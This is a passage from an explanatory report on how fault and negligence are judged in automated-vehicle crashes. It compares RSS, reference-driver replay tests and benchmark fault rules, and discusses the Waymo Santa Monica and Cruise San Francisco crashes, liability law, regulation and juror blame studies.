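Koopman's other main objection is that the companies write the accounts of crashes that US operators must submit to NHTSA. Koopman suspects that lawyers have more say in the wording than engineers. One company said that a vehicle its robotaxi hit had been "improperly" positioned by the tow truck pulling it. Two of the company's robotaxis had hit that vehicle on the same trip, and the company later recalled its software. The left turn in front of a speeding car is also based on a real crash, which injured one person in each vehicle. The company said that the other driver was "at most fault", so the crash did not count against the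 robotaxi.

Independent readers such as Teoh and colleagues can correct for some of this, but they also have to rely on the companies' own descriptions. Courts hear both sides, but a case can take years, and a settlement usually leaves fault undecided.

Koopman would ignore blame when counting deaths and divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. The totals for all fleets then add up to the number of people killed, whereas counting a whole death for every vehicle in a three-car crash would count that death three times. By this method, Waymo had accrued one third of a death from one crash and one seventh from another, about 0.47 in total. Koopman calls this roughly comparable to the figure for human drivers, 0.63 over 100 million miles.

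That comparison mistakenly uses 0.63. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, 0.63 is the probability of at least one fatal crash over that distance. The expected number is 1, and 0.47 should be compared with that. This correction makes Waymo look somewhat better, but two crashes are far too few to establish a rate, as Koopman also says.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

Supporters of at-fault counts, by contrast, argue that it is unfair to count crashes against a robotaxi that didn't cause them. If a robotaxi is waiting for a pedestrian and someone drives into the queue behind it, engineers who study the crash will learn nothing about how the robotaxi drives and find nothing to fix. Supporters add that robotaxis record enough data to establish fault far more often than was possible with human drivers.

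Human drivers also get hit while waiting, and those crashes are in the human figures. When comparing whole fleets, it is therefore fair to count them in both totals, as long as the cars drive in similar places. Filtering them out makes more sense for judging a particular crash or finding a planner's mistakes.

Theodoridis and colleagues show how to filter out unavoidable collisions without deciding who was to blame. They edited a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, half a second to two seconds ahead in the automated car's path. They marked a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 metres per second squared could not have prevented it. If a stationary obstacle is half a second ahead, a car travelling at a steady speed $v$ has $v/2$ metres to stop but needs $v^2/16$ metres, so it can stop in time only at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) or slower.

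Unavoidable collisions made up 22 percent of the half-second cases in one set of scenes and 28 percent in the other, and none occurred at longer distances. Excluding them changed the measured benefit of the planners' reactions by at most 0.2 percentage points. The six planners mostly hit obstacles they had room to stop for, so unavoidable collisions accounted for very little of their poor performance in this test.

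The calculation assumes that the brakes act instantly. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, the limit falls from 29 to about 17 km/h, and a driver who needs a full second could not stop from any speed. So this filter also needs a reference driver model.

If a robotaxi brakes needlessly and is hit from behind while still moving, a filter based on nuPlan's rule removes the crash from the count, but a filter based on avoidability keeps it as long as the replay begins before the braking.

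Koopman proposes publishing counts of both at-fault crashes and all crashes, provided that someone independent assigns blame by a transparent method. If robotaxis had fewer at-fault crashes but the total stayed the same, that would suggest they had shifted blame to human drivers without making the roads safer.

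## Do the criteria agree about the same collision?

An automated car is travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) along a clear lane. A child steps into its path from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The brakes act after 0.5 seconds and slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, and there is no room to swerve. The car covers 6.5 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 8.5 metres for braking. It hits the child at

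$$\sqrt{13^2-2\times7\times8.5}\approx7.1\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 25 km/h.

When the child came into view, the car needed 18.6 metres to stop and had only 15. The collision was unavoidable from that moment, so an investigator who considers only what the car did from then on has to find it not at fault.

The result changes if the car's speed before the child appeared counts. At 11.4 metres per second (41 km/h) or less, the car would have stopped within 15 metres. A rule that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see, taken as ending at the van, therefore puts it at fault. But nobody could have calculated the 11.4 limit beforehand, because it depends on where the car was when the child appeared. If the child had stepped out when the car was only 5 metres away, the limit would have been 5.6 metres per second (20 km/h).

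A rule that treats the space behind the van as occupied must also allow for the later appearance. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) tested a speed limit of this kind in simulation, and the car braked almost to a standstill whenever it approached parked vehicles that could hide someone. Even that limit did not allow for a child jumping out of one of the parked cars.

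A human driver with the same brakes and a response time of one second would have hit the child at about 12 metres per second. The car is therefore not at fault under the substitution test, as long as the human takes over at the car's speed. But a careful human already driving at 9.1 metres per second (33 km/h) or less would have stopped in time.

Whether the car is responsible under RSS depends on which test is applied. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the assumption that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into the road, so the car is not responsible if its speed was reasonable. But it fails Mobileye's more specific pedestrian test, which requires the car's average speed to be lower than the child's. The car averaged 11 metres per second, covering 15 metres in 1.35 seconds, which is faster than any child can run.

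The benchmark rule needs none of these calculations, since *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* counts any contact with a pedestrian against the car. Under nuPlan's version, the car is at fault because its front hit the child. If the child had run into its side instead, the car would not have been at fault, because it was keeping to its lane. Theodoridis and colleagues changed this rule in their own benchmark, so that a moving car is also at fault for side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.

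| Criterion | Is the car at fault? | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Could it have stopped once the child was visible? | No | Its earlier speed does not count |
| Could it have stopped within its view? | Yes | The view ends at the van |
| Passive safety, with hidden space treated as occupied | Yes | Someone may step out at any moment |
| Passive orientation safety | No | It answers only for people in view when it chose its path |
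| RSS, general rule on hidden pedestrians | No, if its speed was reasonable | Hidden pedestrians stay out of the road |
| RSS, specific pedestrian test | Yes | It must cover less distance than the child does |
| Careful human at the car's speed | No | The human takes over when the child appears |
| Careful human at a chosen speed | Yes, if that speed is 9.1 m/s or less | Careful drivers slow down near parked vans |
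| BehaviorBench | Yes | Contact with a pedestrian is always the car's fault |

Most of the disagreement is about whether the car should have been going more slowly before anyone could see the child. The causal measures do not settle this question. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, the car's speed and the child's step both have a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing either would have prevented the collision. Feasible Action-Space Reduction, measured from the moment the child steps out, leaves out the car's approach speed and gives the child the highest possible score towards the car if the child's default action is to wait at the kerb.

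### Three reference models, 408 collisions

Judging how often the choice of criterion matters takes more than one example. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2026) presents CARS, a method that trains one simulated vehicle to provoke collisions with an automated car. CARS produced 408 collisions in simulations based on city traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore.

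The researchers used the Fuzzy Safety Model, the Japanese attentive driver and RSS to run the replay test on each collision. They held the automated car responsible whenever the model being tested avoided the crash. The models could slow the car but not change its path. They repeated the exercise on Chinese motorways and at a German roundabout.

| Collisions for which the machine was responsible (percent) | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese driver | RSS |
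|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| Motorways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| Roundabout | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 |

The last column gives the share of collisions that a car braking according to RSS would have avoided. It does not apply RSS's rule for assigning responsibility, which depends on whether each party made the proper response and might give different results.

On city streets, the machine was responsible under all three models in 73.8 percent of the collisions, and 2.2 percent were unavoidable under all three. In the remaining 24 percent, nearly a hundred collisions, the verdict depended on the model.

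The models also differ in more than strictness. The Japanese driver avoided the fewest collisions overall, 79.7 percent, but some of those were crashes that another model did not avoid. All three models therefore agreed that the machine was responsible in a smaller share of cases, about 6 points lower. The order of the Japanese driver and RSS reversed in collisions from a rival generator, which steers a vehicle into the car's path by a geometric rule. The Japanese driver avoided 36.4 percent of these and RSS only 15.0 percent, although that generator's vehicles often moved in physically unrealistic ways.

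CARS looks for collisions that a careful driver would have avoided, so these percentages don't estimate how often real automated cars are to blame. The best of the three other generators compared reached 44.8 percent under the Fuzzy Safety Model, about half the CARS figure.

At the roundabout, the Japanese driver model avoided no more than 52 percent of collisions, so the models can all have agreed that the machine was responsible in at most 52 percent. They may have agreed more often that it was not responsible.

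The main reason is probably that all three models can only brake. When a car ahead slows down, braking keeps the two vehicles apart. At a roundabout, the other vehicle often comes from the side, and a car that brakes may stop in the other vehicle's path. Steering away might work better. The researchers prove that the share of collisions the Fuzzy Safety Model avoids is a lower limit on the share that some manoeuvre could have avoided. A machine that is not at fault under these models may therefore still have been able to avoid a roundabout collision.

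CARS tested only vehicles. The researchers say that pedestrians and cyclists would need separate responsibility assumptions, so the study's results do not apply to the case of the child and the van.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

A real crash on 23 January 2026 raised almost the same questions. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied video from the car and the school. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27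 km/h) when it hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. In Waymo's model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, these speeds imply that the modelled driver's brakes took effect about 0.3 seconds later than the car's.

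Waymo's comparison applies only one version of the substitution test. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model measures the reaction to a child who is already visible. He says it does not consider whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand, since children commonly appear between vehicles at a school drop-off. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the scene or taken a different route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

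Waymo's own figures suggest that a small difference in speed would have been enough. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that could slow from 17 to 6 mph in the available distance could have stopped completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx15.9\ \text{mph}$$

This assumes the same response time, braking and distance at which the girl appears. A human with a response time between 0.6 and 1 second would have needed to be going about 13 or 14 mph to stop in time. So under the substitution test, the car is at fault if a careful human would have arrived at 13 mph, but not if they would have arrived at 17.

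The speed limits make the case even closer. The limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the Waymo had probably been speeding in the school zone moments before. This is plausible but uncertain, because NTSB's preliminary findings don't include the car's speed in that zone. The car had recently turned a corner and may have been speeding up, and with ordinary acceleration it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph within 5 or 6 metres of leaving the zone.

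A criterion based on rules of conduct also applies to the girl's actions. Santa Monica police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Under Mobileye's pedestrian test, the car would probably still be responsible, because it averaged at least about 11 mph between her appearance and the impact, and a nine-year-old who has just started to run is unlikely to average that speed over a few metres.

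The official investigations cover more than the car's reaction time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an inquiry into whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it obeyed the speed limits. NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a reference driver developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. A replay in which ReD drove the whole approach to the school could test Koopman's objection. The result would depend on how cautious ReD is set to be around schools, and Waymo has an interest in that choice. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could try other settings if they had the crash data.

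### A left turn in San Francisco

Critics thought the car in Santa Monica should have slowed down sooner, whereas in San Francisco on 3 June 2022, a robotaxi's braking put it in another driver's way. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, owned by General Motors, and was turning left across oncoming traffic with nobody at the wheel. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes an oncoming vehicle travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other vehicle went straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

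The police report named the other vehicle as the "party at most fault" because of its speed and its use of the turning lane. Cruise still stopped its cars from making such left turns, updated the software a month later, and filed a recall covering 80 systems. It said the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that NHTSA had suggested the recall notice, and that Cruise agreed out of deference to the agency and for transparency. The old software had made more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind with only one such incident.

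The police compared the drivers' conduct with the rules of the road, while Cruise, in its recall, compared its old software with its new software, in effect replaying the collision with an improved machine in control. Cruise's comparison is useful for deciding what to fix, but it is a harsh test of fault because its engineers wrote the new version knowing how the old one had failed. It would be fairer to consider what a careful driver would have done on seeing a vehicle approach at 40 mph in a turning lane. Such a driver might have waited for it to pass or completed the turn without stopping.

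The formal criteria also disagree here. The robotaxi had stopped, so it is not at fault under passive safety or nuPlan's rule. Passive friendly safety also requires that the other driver had room to stop. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that driver needed about 45 metres to stop from 40 mph, but would have needed only 22 metres from the speed limit. If the gap was between those distances, the robotaxi is at fault unless it was entitled to assume that the other driver was obeying the limit. That assumption would be hard to defend because, by Cruise's account, the software braked after detecting the danger from a speeding vehicle.

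## Does failing a formal criterion amount to negligence?

If someone injured in Cruise's left-turn collision had sued, proving that the robotaxi failed passive friendly safety would not have won the case. The claimant would have had to prove every element of negligence, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) list as a duty, a breach, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. The connection usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Formal criteria cover only parts of this list, and of the separate question whether the claimant was careless too:

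| Element | Closest formal criterion | What the criterion leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The group it protects, such as people in view under passive orientation safety | Anyone the designers did not include |
| Breach | RSS proper response, or a reference driver | Choices made before the modelled situation begins |
| Factual cause | The replay test | Whether the breach made the injury worse |
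| Foreseeability | How often an encounter happens, or what RSS lets a car assume | How bad the harm would be |
| The victim's carelessness | RSS applied to both parties, or causal shares | The victim's age and abilities |

Duty of care is rarely in dispute after a road accident. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) explain in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* that English law has long accepted that drivers owe this duty to other road users. The duty does not depend on where a car's sensors point. Under passive orientation safety, a manufacturer that leaves out side sensors is responsible for less, but an injured pedestrian could argue in court that leaving them out was careless.

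The substitution test combines breach and causation, because a machine passes whenever the reference driver would also have crashed, however badly the machine was driving. Courts treat the two elements separately and consider the injury as well as the collision.

Suppose a car is doing 47 km/h where the limit is 40, and a child steps out 14 metres ahead. If the brakes act after half a second and slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the child at about 29 km/h. At the speed limit it would still have hit the child, but at only 8 km/h. So if fault is judged by replaying the scene at the legal speed, the collision counts as unpreventable and the car is not at fault. But the speeding probably caused most of the injury, and a court could award damages for that.

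### Last clear chance and industry custom

The legal doctrine of last clear chance resembles the test of whether the machine could have stopped. At a time when any carelessness by the claimant barred a claim, courts made an exception if the defendant had the last clear opportunity to avoid the accident. The doctrine goes back to *Davies v Mann* (1842), an English case in which a wagon ran over a donkey that its owner had left on the road with its front legs tied together. The owner still recovered damages because the driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care.

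RSS works much like last clear chance when it assigns all the fault to a car that failed to brake for a driver who had ignored a stop sign. Most US states have largely dropped last clear chance because comparative fault lets courts divide the damages. A court in one of those states would probably assign some of the fault to the driver who ignored the sign.

The numbers in RSS are more like an industry custom. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find a whole industry careless. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the leading US case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

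A court could reason the same way about following distances. In the earlier example at 72 km/h, assuming that the car ahead can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared instead of 8 lengthens the following gap by only a quarter of a second. If every company assumed 8 when many cars could brake harder, a judge might well find the assumption too lax. Failing RSS does not prove negligence either, because a driver who is closer than the RSS distance can often still avoid a crash.

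### A careful human or a reasonable machine?

A court also has to decide whose conduct to compare with the machine's. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court could find this driver negligent whenever it showed less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence.

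One reason for the fiction is specific to the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Software that drives could count as equipment or as a driver. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that calling it a driver avoids this uncertainty and stops control over liability from shifting to the federal government. The human standard also suits juries, who know roughly what careful driving looks like and would not need to understand the software.

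Koopman and Widen treat avoiding negligent driving as one of several separate requirements for an acceptably safe vehicle. Others include posing less overall risk than human drivers and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. On this view, a fleet's good average safety record does not excuse careless driving in a particular crash.

Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, object that machines and humans are good at different things. An automated vehicle can predict events better than a person during a high-speed manoeuvre, so it may deserve more blame for a crash. But it may struggle to understand a cyclist who tries to make eye contact before crossing. The researchers would therefore compare an automated vehicle with a reasonable automated vehicle. One expert would build a library of traffic scenarios, and another would check whether the vehicle's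 behaviour in each was reasonable.

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott had proposed something similar in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Abbott would let suppliers who can show that their machine is safer than a reasonable person be judged under negligence instead of strict liability. The court would examine what the machine did rather than how the supplier designed it. Once machines are safer than people, Abbott would also hold human drivers to the machine's standard.

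The choice of standard matters when a software error delays an automated car's braking by a second and the car hits a stationary one. The automated car passes the human standard, since a human would have crashed too, but fails the machine standard. If Abbott's standard also applied to people, a human driver would be negligent for failing to do something no human can do.

A machine standard can also be too lenient. If no automated vehicle can yet interpret a cyclist's glance, a cyclist who tries to signal with a glance and is hit might have no claim, although a careful human would have stopped. English courts make no such allowance for learner drivers, who must meet the standard of a competent driver (*Nettleship v Weston*, 1971). It seems fairer to require the machine to meet the human standard everywhere and a higher one where it can reliably do better.

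### Can ordinary negligence cope?

Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that courts do not need a new standard. In Casey's view, claimants can prove carelessness from circumstantial evidence, so they have never had to find the fault among millions of lines of code, which many scholars had worried would be impossible. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the nature of an accident. This kind of inference should be easier with automated vehicles than it was with human drivers, because automated vehicles record so much data.

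Casey's main example is a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A Cruise car travelling at 12 mph began to change lanes, then moved back because a minivan ahead was slowing down. A motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, had moved into the gap, and the car clipped him. The police report blamed Nilsson for overtaking when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. This was probably the first such claim against a robot in a US court. The parties settled in 2018.

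A log could show when the motorcycle entered the gap, when the car detected it and when the car turned back. But only a rule of conduct can determine whether a driver who abandons a lane change must give way to someone who has taken the space the driver left. Casey would leave that rule to ordinary negligence law. Formal criteria would then help expert witnesses explain the data, and the jury could accept or reject their assumptions.

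Casey also opposes giving manufacturers blanket protection from liability once their vehicles reach some level of safety. A formal criterion that worked as a complete defence would give similar protection in individual crashes, and would especially benefit a manufacturer that had helped set its parameters.

### Calculating what was foreseeable

The method of de Gelder and Op den Camp counts an encounter as foreseeable if it happens often enough. Kraus and colleagues object that rare events can be critical, and propose using a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. In their version, harm is foreseeable if the burden of preventing it, $B$, is less than its probability, $P$, times the loss, $L$:

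$$B<P\times L$$

They work through an example in which a speeding automated vehicle hits a child who has run after a ball in a quiet neighbourhood. The vehicle expected its chosen course to cost 9,000, counting travel time and safety. Slowing down and stopping abruptly when the ball appeared would have cost 37,000, so the burden is the difference, 28,000. They put the chance of death at 60 percent and of serious injury at 25 percent. They also assign a small cost to the 15 percent chance of no accident. The expected loss is

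$$0.6\times1{,}869{,}000+0.25\times162{,}000+0.15\times7{,}100=1{,}162{,}965$$

The expected loss is far more than the burden, so the harm was foreseeable. In a second version, the child runs onto a busy highway and the vehicle is travelling below the speed limit. Stopping abruptly would cause the vehicle behind to hit it and could kill its passengers, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. The expected loss is lower, at 868,190, so Kraus and colleagues classify the harm as unforeseeable.

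The burden would have to be about 40 times larger to reverse the first result, but the second would change if the burden fell by a little more than half. Kraus and colleagues leave open exactly which costs to count, and that choice could easily matter in a real case.

The word "unforeseeable" is also misleading for the highway, because a child standing beside it with a ball is an obvious danger. The calculation shows that stopping abruptly was too dangerous, which is about breach. Mukherjee and Chang use Hand's formula in this more usual way, to decide whether someone should have taken a precaution. The difference matters because the vehicle might have had a less burdensome precaution, such as slowing down when it first detected the child, which Kraus and colleagues themselves say a reasonable vehicle might do. Treating the harm as unforeseeable could end the claim before a court considered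 that precaution.

### Looking for carelessness in the design

Mukherjee and Chang propose examining how developers built an AI system instead of simulating its conduct, an approach they call "Operational Agency". They treat the goals the system pursued as evidence of its developers' intent, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of their care. The claimant must still prove factual causation and damages in the usual way.

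Mukherjee and Chang apply this to a Cruise crash in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. They argue that staying stopped was a feasible and safer design, and point out that Waymo's guide for emergency services specified a full stop after a collision.

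Most formal criteria would miss this failure because they only cover events up to the first contact. The replay test would show whether a careful driver could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but not whether that driver would have started driving again afterwards. Examining the design can reveal a missing safeguard like this even if no one thought to simulate the situation.

However, part of the argument relies on hindsight. To show that Cruise should have known of the failure, Mukherjee and Chang cite its investigation and recall, which show what the company learned after the crash. Tests or warnings from before October 2023 would be much better evidence of what it could have foreseen.

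### The British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for authorised vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the law for human drivers. In a presentation, Bryn Balcombe quotes the Road Traffic Act 1988, which defines careless driving as driving that falls below what is expected of such a driver. Driving is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. Neither offence requires a collision.

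The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in June 2026. The ten principles include obeying traffic laws and the Highway Code, responding proactively to hazards, and driving predictably. They describe behaviour and do not specify braking rates or response times. The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, partly because early deployments would be too small to provide statistically significant evidence.

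The draft allows reference drivers but limits how manufacturers can build them. Comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A model based on Japanese braking experiments or American traffic would therefore need some justification. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a different benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

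The principles are mainly for deciding whether to authorise a vehicle and for checking the fleet's performance each year. The department says they could also help the government judge a collision and decide on sanctions. A vehicle's departure from one of the principles does not by itself make the company negligent, though a claimant would probably cite it as evidence.

They are not yet in force. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government planned to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the statement was still a draft when MPs debated automated vehicles on 25 November. The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft set no competence requirements for the people who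 repair and recalibrate these vehicles. Poor recalibration could make a vehicle fail a formal criterion even if its software was sound.

### California's notices

California has started with individual traffic violations. Police there previously had no way to ticket a car without a driver. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure that began on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must send it to the department within 72 hours. If the officer reasonably believed the car's driving endangered others, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A manufacturer that fails to report a notice may have its permit restricted or lose it.

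A notice is an officer's allegation and requires no collision or injury, so it does not establish negligence. The department can act against a whole fleet on the same basis. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The company said the incidents near one of these zones, on Highway 101, involved no collisions or injuries. Without an injury, nobody could bring a negligence claim, but the regulator had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

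### Has a formal criterion counted as proof?

Regulators have accepted formal criteria for approving vehicles, such as the driver models in UN Regulation 157. Accepting a model for vehicle approval is different from accepting it as proof of negligence or as a defence to a negligence claim.

It is unclear whether any court has accepted RSS, passive safety or a reference driver for either purpose. The Nilsson settlement left the question open. The closest established rule may be Ohio's assured clear distance rule. Violating it is enough to prove a human driver's breach, but the parties can still dispute whether an obstacle was reasonably discernible.

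After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo publicly compared its car with an attentive human. This is close to a formal defence, although Waymo did not make it in court. The comparison has not ended the official investigations, which also cover how cautiously the car drove before the girl appeared. Complying with an approved criterion would probably still help a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang note that US product law treats compliance with safety regulations as relevant evidence.

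### Whom do people blame?

Juries decide many US negligence cases, so it matters how ordinary people assign blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine et al., 2018) studied cars in which a human and a machine shared control. One driver was in charge, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Participants read about a crash that killed a pedestrian and rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility.

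In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who had made the mistake, and blamed humans and machines about equally. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both drivers had made mistakes, but participants blamed the machine less than the human.

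In the first experiment, with 786 participants in the main analysis, a machine in charge of a car received an average rating of 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was human, although it did the same thing in both cases. In the second experiment, a fully autonomous car was rated 76. When a machine shared control with a human, the machine was rated 60 as the main driver and 49 as the backup, while humans were rated about 73 and 70 in the same roles.

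These participants did not follow last clear chance, because the driver with the final opportunity to prevent the crash did not receive more blame in either experiment. They also rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable does not explain how they assigned blame. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty machines in shared-control cars, and that federal rules might regulate these cars better.

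The effect may not extend to robotaxis, which have no human at the wheel to share the blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite a contrary study by Franklin and colleagues, in which people assigned more blame to automated drivers than to humans in every situation tested.

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when people blame a machine that the law cannot hold liable. They asked 199 US participants to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. None of the four involved vehicles. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

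Thirty-six percent of participants had put some fault on the AI. When they had to move it, they shifted some to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant cases, depending on how the researchers counted. Jurors in a robotaxi case might do something similar. If they moved ten points of the car's fault to a pedestrian who already had 45 percent, the pedestrian would recover nothing in most US states. Koopman and Widen's Computer Driver might prevent this, because jurors could blame the car and the manufacturer would answer for the car's entire share.

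In a final round, a calculator showed the participants how their percentages would affect the damages. They rarely changed their findings enough to cross a legal threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than the damages. Real jurors may behave differently because they hear witnesses and discuss the case.

### When a criterion disagrees with ordinary judgement

Disagreement with common sense does not always count against a formal criterion, although Mobileye defended RSS partly by arguing that its verdicts match common sense. If people blame a machine less because a human also made a mistake, a criterion that judges the machine's conduct separately may be fairer. A criterion can also protect against hindsight by using only what the machine could have known at the time. Many people would probably accept such corrections if they saw how their judgements varied between identical cases.

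Other disagreements arise because the criterion leaves something out. People who blame the driver who ignored a stop sign understand that the other car could have braked, but they also care that the first driver created the danger, which is not part of RSS. RSS also leaves this out when the car passes parked vans too fast and then brakes perfectly. Explaining the formula would not resolve these objections, and a court would have good reason to depart from it.

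How a criterion was chosen also affects whether others should accept it. The British principles went through a public consultation and will need Parliament's approval. The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but often found it ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, not statistics. Precise numbers would remove some of the ambiguity, but the public would need to know what a number allows. For example, they could debate whether a car may pass parked vans too fast to stop for a child. Few could usefully say whether $a_{\min}$ should be 4 or 6. So far, engineers from the companies that build the cars have had much of the say over such values.

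## What evidence does a finding of fault need, and who holds it?

Applying a formal criterion requires measurements, and after a collision the machine holds most of them. A pedestrian carries no recorder, so data on the pedestrian's path usually comes from the machine's sensors. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineers' association, notes that the driving system "could be the only witness of a collision event".

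| Criterion | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance and passive safety | Speeds, gap, response time, and how hard the machine could brake on that surface |
| Limits of view | What the sensors covered, and when the other party became detectable |
| RSS | Both parties' speeds and positions from before the gap became unsafe |
| Reference driver | Both paths from before the machine's first questionable decision |
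| Causal shares | The moves open to each party, and who sent or withheld which command |
| Simulators' fault rule | Positions, headings and speeds at contact |
| The machine's own specification | Software version, settings, and any faults in sensors or brakes |

The software version matters because companies keep changing it. Cruise updated its cars a month after the left-turn crash of 2022, so anyone who tested one that autumn would have been testing different software from that in the crash.

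Criteria based on visibility require camera images or other raw sensor data, because only these can show that someone was in plain view. A log of the objects that the software detected is not enough, since it leaves out whatever the software missed, which may include the pedestrian whose visibility is in question.

### When one metre decides the verdict

Take the earlier automated car that brakes late at 50 km/h and hits a stationary car 20 metres ahead. Working as specified, it would have stopped in 18.9 metres, with about a metre to spare, so it is at fault when judged by its own specification. But a small error in any one of the inputs would reverse that:

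| Input | Value used | Verdict changes at |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | 51.6 km/h |
| Response time | 0.20 s | 0.28 s |
| Braking | 6.0 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| Distance at which the obstacle came into view | 20 m | 18.9 m |

Smaller errors can add up to the same effect. If the speed is uncertain by 1 km/h, the response time by 0.05 seconds and the braking by 0.3 metres per second squared, no single error changes the verdict, but together they put the stopping distance between 16.7 and 21.1 metres. A civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not, so it might still find the car at fault, because most of that range is below 20 metres. A criminal court would need more certainty.

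Ordinary crash recorders are often less precise than this. Under the US rule, as PocketLaw reproduces it, they store the car's speed twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. A footnote in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows a sample labelled as one second before the crash to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared loses 22 km/h in one second. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to require future cars to record ten samples a second over 20 seconds.

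### What the UN rules require cars to store

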